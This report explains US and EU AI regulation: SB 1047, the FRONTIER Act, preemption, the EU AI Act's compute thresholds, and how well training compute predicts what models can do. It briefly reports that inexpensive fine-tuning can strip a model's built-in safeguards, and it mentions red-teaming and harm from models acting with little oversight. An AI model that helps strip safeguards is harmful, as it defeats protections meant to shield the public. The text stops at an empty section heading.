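# Compute Thresholds, Risk-Based Rules and a Single National Framework for Regulating AI in the United States

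## What is being argued over?

The debate over regulating artificial intelligence in the United States is about two questions. The first is which AI models, companies or uses a law should cover, and the second is whether Congress should replace state rules with a single national law. Congress has passed no general law regulating AI, so the states went first. On September 29, 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed the most disputed state bill, Senate Bill 1047, a safety bill for the largest AI models. Most of the positions people now take on what a law should cover had already appeared in the debate over that veto.

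The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but only if that computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices.

Compute is measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations. Each is a single step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. (SB 1047 also counted whole-number operations.) In training, a developer feeds a model data and adjusts its weights, the numbers that help determine how it turns an input into an output. The total arithmetic in that stage is the model's training compute. The bill did not count inference compute, the arithmetic a model does later when it answers a user. The number 10^26 is a one followed by 26 zeros. A computing cluster running at 10^20 operations a second, the smallest the bill would have regulated,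 would need a million seconds at full speed, or about eleven and a half days, to perform that many operations. Real training runs take longer because they fall short of full speed.

The bill applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. For 10^26 operations, that is one dollar per 10^18. Once cloud prices fell below that rate, a developer could pass 10^26 and still have no obligations under the bill. A state agency was to reset the compute figure each year from 2027, but it could not change the dollar figure, which moved only with inflation.

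Before training a model, the few developers above both thresholds would have had to protect it against theft, build in a way to shut it down completely, and write and follow a safety protocol that included tests for dangerous abilities. Before release, they would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm". That meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or something comparable, including crimes by a model acting with little human oversight. If an unreasonable risk of such harm remained, the developer could not have released the model. An outside auditor would have checked compliance every year from 2026, and developers would have had 72 hours to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general. A violation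 that hurt people or property could have brought a fine of up to 10 percent of the cost of the training compute, and up to 30 percent for a later violation. For a model just over the cost threshold, those maximums would have been $10 million and $30 million.

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the California bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

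In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) made two objections to how the bill chose which models to regulate. First, he argued that size is a poor guide to danger. Smaller, specialized models might turn out to be as dangerous as the large ones or more so, and a law aimed only at the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". Second, he objected that the bill did not consider whether a system would be used in high-risk settings or involve critical decisions or sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He did not oppose regulation itself or California acting first, and he wrote that a California-only approach might well be warranted, especially if Congress did nothing.

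The bill's text supports some of these objections better than others. A dangerous model trained with less than 10^26 operations would have escaped the bill's requirements, including testing. The complaint about basic functions is weaker. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the bill did not restrict functions. He argued that its standard was whether a model was safe to release, and that a developer who met this standard had no further duties. This is slightly overstated, since audits and yearly reviews would have continued after release, but those also concerned catastrophic harm, so using a model for a basic task such as summarizing an email would have added no requirements.

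A developer whose model passed the 10^26 threshold had to test it, and whether the model could be released depended on the level of risk. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published in the AI newsletter Transformer the month after the veto, defends this two-stage design, in which compute is used to choose which models to test and restrictions follow only from the results. It argues that testing every new model would burden startups with expensive evaluations that mostly found nothing.

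### Five possible triggers

A trigger is a fact that makes a legal duty apply. AI laws and bills use five types, and traffic rules offer a familiar example of each.

- A compute threshold applies to models trained with more than a stated amount of compute. Truck licensing works this way: above a certain weight the driver needs a special license, however gently the truck handles.
- A size threshold looks at the developer's revenue or spending. A city might ask a delivery firm with five hundred vans for a written safety plan and ask nothing of a plumber with one.
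- A capability threshold applies when tests show that a model can do something dangerous. The everyday counterpart is the emissions test, which a small car can fail and a large one pass.
- A use-based rule depends on what the AI system is for, such as hiring or lending. An ordinary sedan needs a taxi license once it carries paying passengers.
- Case-by-case judgment leaves the matter to an official who looks at the particular model, much as a police officer can order a car with bald tires off the road.

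The criteria for deciding which AI to regulate can be checked at different times. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, and a company's accounts already exist. Dangerous abilities show up only in testing, after someone has paid for at least part of the training. Use can be checked only later, when a customer is using the model. An official can make a judgment at any point, but a company cannot look it up in advance.

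Thresholds use compute and revenue as proxies for risk, which nobody can measure directly. In 2025 comments, LawAI (the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group) said the purpose of a threshold is to set a clear and verifiable bar that correlates with the risk or benefit a policy targets. LawAI also accepted that any such number will go out of date, and that lawmakers therefore need a quick way to change it.

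Newsom's own advisers took a position closer to the bill he vetoed than to his reasons for vetoing it. He convened the group of experts in September 2024, and their final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), appeared the next June. They considered four kinds of threshold, which Mondaq's *California Releases Comprehensive Report for AI Governance* lists as company size, training compute, benchmark performance, and impact, such as the number of users. According to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025), the group cautioned against relying on developer characteristics such as headcount, which could miss important players, and thought training compute might be the "most attractive option". LawAI agreed for the time being, provided that lawmakers combined compute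 with other measures.

Drafters now tend to combine triggers. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, uses four of the five. It starts with a compute threshold of 10^26 operations. Developers would face heavier duties if, over three years, they had spent at least $1 billion on AI and taken in more than $50 million, and still heavier duties above $10 billion of spending and $5 billion of revenue. Developers in those two upper tiers would have to check their models for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, defined roughly as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from one incident. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model on finding that such a risk was imminent. The sponsors left the fifth trigger, use, largely to the states.

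### Two meanings of "risk-based"

Hardly anyone in this debate opposes risk-based rules, but the term covers two quite different proposals. Some people want the rules to depend on what an AI system is used for, and to be strict where a mistake would deprive someone of a job or a loan. Others want them to depend on what a model has shown it can do, and to be strict where tests find that it could help someone build a weapon.

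The difference between a model and a system underlies this debate. A model is the trained set of weights, and a system is the product built around it, with an interface, access to data, and perhaps tools and filters. The same model can be used in a tutoring app, a loan-screening service and a programming assistant. The risk from use varies among these products, but a dangerous capability in the model may be present in all of them unless a product's safeguards block it.

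The two proposals also tend to apply to different companies. A developer builds a model, and a deployer uses it with customers, staff or the public. A bank that screens loan applications with a model licensed from an AI company is a deployer. OpenAI is both, since it trains its models and runs ChatGPT. Capability thresholds apply mostly to developers, while use-based rules apply mostly to deployers, although a legislature can add duties for developers to use-based rules.

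The two meanings can give opposite answers. A small model that ranks job applicants can wrong many people but would be no help to anyone making a weapon. Recent US state laws and federal bills define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Such a model might be used only to write birthday verses and still be able to plan a cyberattack. A use-based rule for hiring would cover only the first model, and a capability threshold for cyberattacks would cover only the second.

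Newsom's veto message mixes different meanings of "risk". He first asked whether the law should evaluate a system's "actual risks" regardless of its cost or compute, which sounds like a call for testing. Two paragraphs later, he objected that the bill ignored whether a system was deployed in "high-risk environments", which is a matter of use. A legislature persuaded by the first remark would write a testing law, while one persuaded by the second would write something closer to Colorado's anti-discrimination act of May 2024. Inside Global Tech contrasted that act with SB 1047 while the California bill was awaiting Newsom's decision.

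The two laws would address different problems. Transformer concedes that compute thresholds are poorly suited to some urgent problems, including racial bias and sexual images made without consent. Use-based rules would miss a person who asks an ordinary chatbot for help with a pathogen, because that person does not register as a deployer in a high-risk field. This difference is a reason to prefer the narrower terms "use-based rule" and "capability threshold" wherever "risk-based" alone would be unclear.

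### How coverage shapes a national law

Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. The Constitution makes federal law supreme, so Congress can expressly state which state laws it overrides. Courts can also infer preemption when a state law conflicts with a federal one, or when federal rules cover a field so fully that they leave no room for state law. SB 1047 included a clause under which it would not have applied wherever federal law preempted it.

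How much state law a federal law displaces depends on whether Congress sets a floor, which lets states make stricter rules, or a ceiling, which doesn't. The federal minimum wage is a floor, and many states require more. If Congress gave AI developers fifteen days to report a serious incident, California could still require a report within 72 hours under a floor, but a ceiling would make fifteen days the rule in every state.

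People who want a ceiling usually point to the patchwork of state laws, which subjects a company to different AI rules in different states. Representative Scott Peters, a Democratic cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, offered the bill as the alternative to "a fifty-state patchwork" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). A moratorium is a blunter tool, barring state AI laws for a fixed period whether or not a federal rule replaces them. The House passed a ten-year moratorium in 2025, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 (Trahan, 2026, *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*).

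The disputes over coverage and preemption are linked because the definitions that set whom a federal law covers also help decide which state laws it overrides. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers concerning openness about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how they manage that risk, or incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as the intended targets. States would keep their power over deployers and users. For example, a state law on how employers may use AI in hiring would survive as long as it put no duties on developers about how they train, test or release a model.

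This clause also depends on the compute threshold, because the FRONTIER Act defines catastrophic risk as a risk from a frontier model, meaning one above 10^26 operations. On a plain reading, a state could still demand safety disclosures about a smaller model, and if the Commerce Department raised the threshold, as the bill would allow, states could demand them about more models. The wording on incident reports is looser and may block more state rules. But a developer that has passed 10^26 and falls below the bill's size threshold, having spent less than $1 billion on AI in three years, would not have to publish a safety framework or undergo an annual audit under the federal law, and states could not require either.

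If the sponsors had based the bill on how AI is used, and preempted state law on the same subject, state rules on hiring and lending would be at risk, while California's frontier law might stand. Someone can therefore support a bill's compute threshold but oppose the bill because of the threshold's effect on state law.

As of early December 2026, several state AI laws are in force and no federal statute displaces them. California's frontier law took effect in January, New York and Illinois have passed their own, and other states regulate particular uses. In Congress, eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats won both the House and the Senate in the November 3 midterms and take control in January 2027, giving President Trump an opposition Congress for his last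 two years (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) expects Democrats to pass a bill within months that is stronger than the FRONTIER Act and has narrower preemption, though it would still need the president's signature.

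## How does a compute threshold work?

A compute threshold is useful only if a developer can tell whether a model exceeds it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two ways to estimate training compute. The Commission is the European Union's executive body and enforces the EU's rules on these models.

### Estimating training compute

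The first method needs two facts: how many parameters a model has and how much data the developer trained it on. Parameters are mostly the model's weights. Developers count text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, then training compute C is roughly

C ≈ 6 × P × D

The 6 is roughly the number of arithmetic operations that training takes per parameter for each token. The model first makes a prediction, which takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. The computer then works backward through the network to find how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four operations per parameter.

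Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The research group Epoch AI gives the same figure. It is nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 and a little over a third of the American threshold of 10^26. To reach 10^26 with a model of that size, Meta would have needed to train it on about 41 trillion tokens.

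The formula works for "dense" models, which use every parameter for each token. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for those P should be the number used per token.

The second method starts from the hardware. Multiply the number of chips (N) by the time they ran in seconds (L), their top speed in operations per second (H), and the share of that speed they actually reached (U):

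C = N × L × H × U

The last term, utilization, matters because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. In one of the Commission's examples, an image model took 200,000 chip-hours to train on chips with a top speed of about 300 trillion operations a second. At an assumed utilization of 50 percent, the training took about 10^23 FLOP. At the same utilization, Llama's 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP would take about 21 million chip-hours on newer chips with a top speed of 989 trillion operations a second, or 16,000 chips running for eight weeks.

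The compute used to train a model depends on the amount of training text as well as the model's size. One of the Commission's examples has 3.8 billion parameters and took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train. Another has only 600 million parameters but took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, because it trained on eleven times as much text.

The Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30 percent. That margin makes no difference for Llama, but a developer that reports 9 × 10^24 could have used almost 1.2 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. Outsiders have a harder time estimating compute because many companies publish neither their token counts nor their chip-hours. For some of these companies' models, Epoch AI estimates compute from benchmark scores. When it tried this on models whose compute it knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

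### The EU's two thresholds

The EU AI Act puts its duties on the "provider" of a model, meaning whoever develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name. The provider can be based anywhere, so the rules reach American companies. (The Act's separate rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, don't depend on compute.)

The lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, comes from the Commission's guidelines, not from the Act. It helps determine whether a model is "general-purpose". A model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP probably is if it can generate language, or make images or video from text, but this is only an indication. A model that took 10^24 FLOP to train is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech, and a model below the threshold can be general-purpose if it handles a wide range of tasks well. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical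 documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from the first two duties.

The Act itself sets the higher threshold, 10^25. It presumes that a model above this threshold has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk, meaning roughly a risk of large-scale harm to health, safety, security or fundamental rights across the EU. The provider must then test the model, including with adversarial tests that try to make it misbehave. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against attack. Open-source models are not exempt at this level.

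The provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of passing 10^25, or of learning that it will. This can mean notifying before training begins, because companies reserve their computing power in advance and can estimate the total then. The notice must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain how the provider reached it. A company that expects to stay below the threshold has to keep tracking its total in case it goes over.

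A provider can try to rebut the presumption by arguing, with its notice, that its model does not pose systemic risk despite the compute, but it bears the burden of proof. The most promising argument is that the model isn't among the most advanced, since the Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models. Actual or forecast benchmark results would be the obvious evidence. The Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards have made the model safe, because in its view such a model still poses risks that someone has to keep managing. The duties apply while the Commission considers the case. They end if it agrees with the provider, but the provider must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

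Under this definition, the threshold is fixed, but the standard for "most advanced" rises as models improve. A model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP would have been among the most advanced in 2023. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3, released in early 2025, took 4.6 × 10^26, almost forty times as much. A provider whose model is just above 10^25 today would therefore have a fair chance of rebutting the presumption, but it would still have to make the argument.

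The Commission can also designate a model below the 10^25 threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The law's introductory text, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, lists the kinds of evidence that count, including the quality and size of the training data, the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. A provider can ask for a review of the designation after six months.

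*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) proposes using this power on ESM3, a model of proteins trained with about 10^24 FLOP. This would be difficult because only a general-purpose model can pose systemic risk under the Act, and a protein model doesn't meet the Commission's test for one, which is generating language, images or video. The Commission would have to find that ESM3 is general-purpose despite not meeting this test, and then that its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

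### What counts toward the total

A training run has several stages, so the total compute depends on which of them count. For the 10^25 threshold, the EU counts all compute that contributed to the model's abilities. This includes pre-training (the long first run on a huge body of data), fine-tuning (the further training that shapes how the model behaves), and the generation of artificial training data, unless that data is publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute used to generate all 100 counts.

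Compute used for safety testing and failed experiments does not count toward the threshold. When a developer uses a large "parent" model to train a smaller one, a technique called distillation, the guidelines also exclude the parent's compute from the smaller model's total. A small model can therefore acquire much of what a large one learned and stay below 10^25 floating-point operations. The rules still cover the large model if it is on the EU market, but the systemic-risk duties do not apply to the small one unless the Commission designates it.

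In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, propose counting only pre-training compute. They argue that the known statistical links between compute and performance concern pre-training, that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1 percent more compute, and that remeasuring a model after every round of fine-tuning is impractical. They also acknowledge that improvements after pre-training can match the effect of a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. Their 1 percent figure is now out of date, as developers put far more compute into the later stages. The EU's broader count is harder to apply but better fits how companies now build models.

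According to the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would mean training on more than 5.2 trillion additional tokens. Hardly any companies do this, and the Commission says the rule is mainly for the future. If the company cannot determine or estimate the original compute, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 for any other.

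A company that exceeds that limit when modifying an ordinary general-purpose model has to document only its own changes, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. If the original model posed systemic risk, the company takes on all the systemic-risk duties. California's SB 1047 would instead have used a fixed number, covering a fine-tuned version of a covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

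Neither approach would catch someone who spends a few thousand dollars on fine-tuning to remove a model's safeguards. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) finds that fine-tuning can defeat controls built into the model, but controls run by the platform hosting the model can survive.

### What changed in 2026

The 10^25 threshold did not change when the EU amended the AI Act in July 2026. The amending package, the Digital Omnibus, delayed the rules on high-risk uses, but the European Commission's *Article 51*, which shows the text as of July 27, still has the original number. The guidance on compute also appears unchanged. In May the Commission's website still offered the version of July 18, 2025, and at the end of July the law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gave the same 10^23 figure for general-purpose models.

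Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, order a provider to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reported that by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Models that were on the market before August 2, 2025, have until August 2, 2027, to comply.

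In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had also urged the Commission to update the number, that the Commission had not committed to doing so, and that tens of further models would probably cross the threshold within months. The Act requires the Commission to amend the number when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. The Commission does so through a delegated act, a type of secondary law that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the national governments object. But the Act has no formula or timetable for adjusting the number.

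*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a proposal to raise the threshold to 10^26 and review it periodically. The higher threshold would cover far fewer models, and Llama 3.1 405B would no longer count. In mid-2025, Epoch AI counted 33 publicly known models above 10^25 and had numerical estimates for 25 of them. Only two of those 25, Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, were estimated to be above 10^26, and the estimate for Claude was speculative.

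It isn't obvious whether the threshold should go up or down. Heim and Koessler point out that better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less compute, which is a reason to lower it. But there is a reason to raise it if tests show that models just above the threshold are fairly harmless, or if cheaper computing brings small companies into scope. Either way, a fixed number goes out of date quickly. Heim and Koessler put the growth in training compute at about four times a year, and at that rate the largest training run goes from 10^25 to 10^26 in about 20 months.

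### The 2023 executive order

The United States had a compute threshold before the EU did. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued on October 30, 2023, required companies to report to the federal government on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. They had to disclose training that was planned or under way, describe how they protected the model's weights from theft, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. The threshold triggered only these reporting requirements, so a company that met them could still train and release the model.

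For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins, the order set the threshold a thousand times lower, at 10^23 FLOP. These models are usually much smaller than chatbots, but the government worried that they could help someone design a pathogen. ESM3 was trained with 10^24 FLOP, well above the American threshold for biology and well below the EU's general one. A threshold for a single field can cover a small specialized model without covering every chatbot of the same size, but someone has to decide in advance which fields are dangerous.

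The order also required reports about computing clusters that could exceed 10^20 operations a second and had very fast internal networks. This let the government know who had the means to train a very large model, whether or not they were doing so.

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term. The order had been in force for under fifteen months, and its main threshold may not have covered any model released in that time. Both models that Epoch AI estimated to be above 10^26 came out after the revocation, although it could not estimate some earlier ones, including OpenAI's o1. Companies also had to report training in progress, so the government could have learned about larger models before the public did. The state frontier laws and the FRONTIER Act still use the 10^26 figure.

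### The case for compute as a first filter

Compute is an indirect measure, but Heim and Koessler argue that it is currently the best way to pick out models that deserve a closer look. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, most of them at LawAI, reaches the same conclusion. The two works are not independent, since Lennart Heim is an author of both. Heim also worked on a study by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) for the Commission's research service. That study, in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, proposes regular reviews of the EU threshold.

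Supporters of compute thresholds argue first that compute is easier to measure than danger. A developer can easily calculate compute as a single number, while experts can disagree about whether a model is dangerous. The 30 percent margin of error and the disputes over fine-tuning make the number less exact than it looks, but a 30 percent error matters little when the largest models use many times more compute than the threshold.

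The strongest argument for a compute threshold is that compute, unlike test results or user numbers, can be estimated before training starts. A regulator can therefore know about a powerful model months before anyone can use it. Erben and colleagues propose that providers notify the Commission once they commit resources to pre-training.

In principle, outsiders can also check how much compute a developer used. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, so it can confirm the total without seeing the model or its data. This works less well for developers that own their data centers. So far, the rules have relied on figures that developers report themselves, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

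A high threshold also has the advantage of sparing small firms, universities and individual researchers, because training a model above it is expensive. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimated that training a model at the 10^25 threshold costs tens of millions of euros. But as computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers firms with smaller budgets, unless the law also sets a minimum training cost, as SB 1047 did.

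Compute thresholds are based on the assumption that more compute tends to mean more capability and more risk. The link is real but loose, so both works support using compute only as an initial filter that selects models for notification and testing, not as the final judgment of how dangerous a model is or which safeguards it needs. Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy for what a model can do and an "even cruder proxy" for the risk of large-scale harm. They would allow precautionary safeguards based on compute alone, provided that a developer can drop them if they prove unnecessary. They also think most AI regulation should not depend on compute at all.

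The US order met this condition easily, because it only required companies to report information. The EU AI Act mostly meets it, in Heim and Koessler's view. Passing the 10^25 threshold leads to an assessment, and what the provider must do to reduce risk depends on the results. But an exemption is harder to get than the filter idea suggests. Even a provider whose tests go well must keep assessing the model throughout its life, unless it can persuade the Commission that the model never belonged in the category.

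Pistillo and colleagues themselves would sometimes give compute a larger role. They suggest that courts could treat high training compute as a sign that a developer should have foreseen harm, which could affect who pays damages. This is harder to reconcile with using compute as a first filter. Test results are better evidence of what a developer could have foreseen, and they should normally exist by the time a case reaches court.

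If a harmless model exceeds a compute threshold, its developer pays for some unnecessary tests, but those tests correct the mistake. If a dangerous model stays below the threshold, the rules may never require anyone to test it. The EU's power to designate smaller models and the US order's lower threshold for biology were both attempts to catch such models. How often a threshold misses dangerous models depends on how closely training compute tracks what models can do.

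## How well does training compute predict what a model can do?

Training compute predicts performance fairly well among language models of similar age built by similar methods, but much less well when models differ in type, age or method. This is a problem for a legal threshold, which stays in force while models and methods change.

### The evidence for a link

Epoch AI relies on the link between compute and performance to estimate undisclosed training compute from scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. For each benchmark, its researchers fit a curve of score against compute, using models whose compute they know. The curve is S-shaped because scores level off near the minimum for weak models and near the maximum for strong ones. The researchers then use each curve to estimate a model's undisclosed compute from its score, and take the median across benchmarks.

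To test the method, they hid each known total in turn and estimated it from the remaining data. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 percent range of 1.1 to 5. For Llama 3.1 405B they got 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, against a true figure of 3.8 × 10^25. For the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2 they got 4.6 × 10^24, more than four times the true figure. Epoch's estimates for models above 10^25 FLOP span a factor of more than forty, so even rough estimates can separate the largest models from the rest.

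The link has a known basis. As a developer adds parameters (P) and training tokens (D), a model's loss (L), which measures how badly it predicts the next token, falls along a curve:

L = E + A / P^α + B / D^β

E is the error that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to experiments. The last two terms shrink as P and D grow. Compute is about 6 × P × D, so more compute usually means lower loss, with diminishing returns.

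*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) describes a second curve, which converts loss into accuracy on a task. This conversion is less dependable because accuracy can stay flat for a long time and then jump, and on some benchmarks larger models do worse than smaller ones. A regulator worried about weapons or hacking cares about a few specific tasks, and loss is least informative about performance on those.

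Epoch's researchers excluded some models from their method, though a compute threshold written into law makes no such exceptions. They left out reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before answering, because their scores may relate to training compute differently. They also excluded Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro because it came out later than the models behind the curves, and better algorithms would have led the researchers to overestimate how much compute Google had used.

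### Better algorithms

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite estimates that the amount needed falls by a factor of two to six each year. An ability that first required 10^26 operations would therefore require 10^25 after a little over three years at the slowest rate, or about fifteen months at the fastest.

Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a newsletter essay from April 2024, argues that this trend follows from AI companies' business incentives. Banking law can use a bank's size as a trigger because banks generally want to grow. Compute, by contrast, is a cost that AI companies would try to cut even without a legal incentive.

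*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) gives examples of small models beating large ones. Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed the older Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. On one public leaderboard, the best scores for models of up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 to 77 percent in two years.

These comparisons overstate the problem for compute thresholds because they count parameters rather than operations. Meta trained the small Llama on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developer used 3.5 trillion. The formula above gives about 7 × 10^23 operations for Llama and about 4 × 10^24 for Falcon. Falcon thus had about twenty times as many parameters but used only about five times as much compute. Both models were well below the EU's 10^25 threshold.

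Defenders of thresholds answer that efficiency gains mostly help developers who are behind the leaders. Transformer argued in 2024 that the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute, so new dangers would probably appear in such models first. Heim and Koessler also suggest measuring "effective compute", which adjusts the raw total for better algorithms. If methods had become three times as efficient since a base year, a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would count as 1.5 × 10^26. But the multiplier is hard to choose. Estimates of the yearly efficiency gain range from twofold to sixfold, so two years of progress could multiply the total by between 4 and 36.

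### Reinforcement learning and GPT-5

OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, soon cast doubt on Transformer's claim about the leading models. It was one of the largest models of its time but was widely seen as a disappointment. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that an Epoch analyst believed OpenAI itself thought GPT-4.5 was worse at programming than a smaller Anthropic model.

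GPT-5 followed in August 2025 and set a new state of the art. Epoch AI's median estimate of its training compute is 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and GPT-5 probably took less than 10^26. If OpenAI had scaled up as it did for earlier generations, pre-training alone would have taken about 10^27. So one of the strongest models in the world was probably below the 10^26 threshold in US state laws and federal bills, though well above the EU's.

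Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes GPT-5's lower compute to reinforcement learning. In this stage after pre-training, the model attempts problems that software can often check, such as math questions, and training makes successful approaches more likely. Developers used to spend about a hundred times as much compute on pre-training as on everything after it. From late 2024, new reinforcement learning techniques let them match a model's performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. In Epoch's illustration, a model given $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of later training performs as well as one given $200 million and $2 million.

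The estimates for GPT-4.5 show how uncertain such comparisons are. Epoch's list of large models puts its training compute at 6.4 × 10^25 operations, below the American threshold of 10^26. But Epoch's article on GPT-5 puts GPT-4.5's training cost only slightly below that of xAI's Grok 4, which took about $500 million and 5 × 10^26 operations. At that rate, roughly 10^18 operations per dollar, even $200 million would have bought 2 × 10^26. The lower estimate is based on benchmark scores, and would be too low if GPT-4.5 used its compute inefficiently. An estimate above 10^26 therefore seems more plausible, but outsiders can't be certain that GPT-4.5 crossed the threshold.

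Reinforcement learning also changes what a model gains from each unit of compute. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) compares how much a model can learn per token in pre-training and in reinforcement learning. Late in pre-training, each token of text offers about 3 bits of information. In reinforcement learning, a model may write 10,000 tokens or more before it learns whether it succeeded, which is at most one bit. These figures are upper limits, not measurements of what models actually learn. The essay suggests that pre-training improves a model across thousands of subjects, while reinforcement learning deepens the skills that the developer chose to train. If the essay is right, two models with the same total training compute could differ greatly in a skill such as hacking.

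The pace of improvement fits the view that something besides larger pre-training runs now matters. Epoch AI (2026) combines many benchmarks into a single capability index. The top score on this index has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

Supporters of thresholds can reply that GPT-5 was an exception. Epoch expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs, because reinforcement learning compute could not keep growing at its recent rate, which one estimate put at tenfold every four months. At that rate, reinforcement learning that starts at 1 percent of pre-training compute would match it after eight months, and further growth would substantially raise the total. The EU's threshold counts reinforcement learning compute, so a model trained with ever more of it would eventually cross the threshold.

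### Inference compute

A developer can also improve a model's performance after training by using more compute to answer each question, known as inference compute. The model might reason for longer, or produce hundreds of answers from which a program picks the best. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) estimate in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual inference compute can make up for training with about 100 times less compute. A model trained with 10^24 operations could then match one trained with 10^26. Ansari points out that the EU threshold and the old US order both ignore inference compute.

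For a commercial product, this substitution often increases total compute, because the developer trains the model once but runs inference for every answer. Suppose an ordinary answer takes 10^15 operations, roughly what a model with 500 billion parameters needs to produce 1,000 tokens. At 1,000 times the work, each answer takes almost 10^18 extra operations, and after about 100 million answers the extra inference has used as much compute as the developer saved on training. A popular chatbot would reach that many answers quickly.

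The economics look different for a small group that wants to solve one hard problem. A thousand such answers would take about 10^21 operations, a tiny fraction of a large training run. The capacity to do this is also growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 finding that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

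Pistillo and Villalobos, who want to keep thresholds, recommend that regulators account for inference. That would make compute less appealing as a trigger, because a developer can estimate its training compute in advance but can't know how much compute a future customer will use to run the model.

### Distillation and training data

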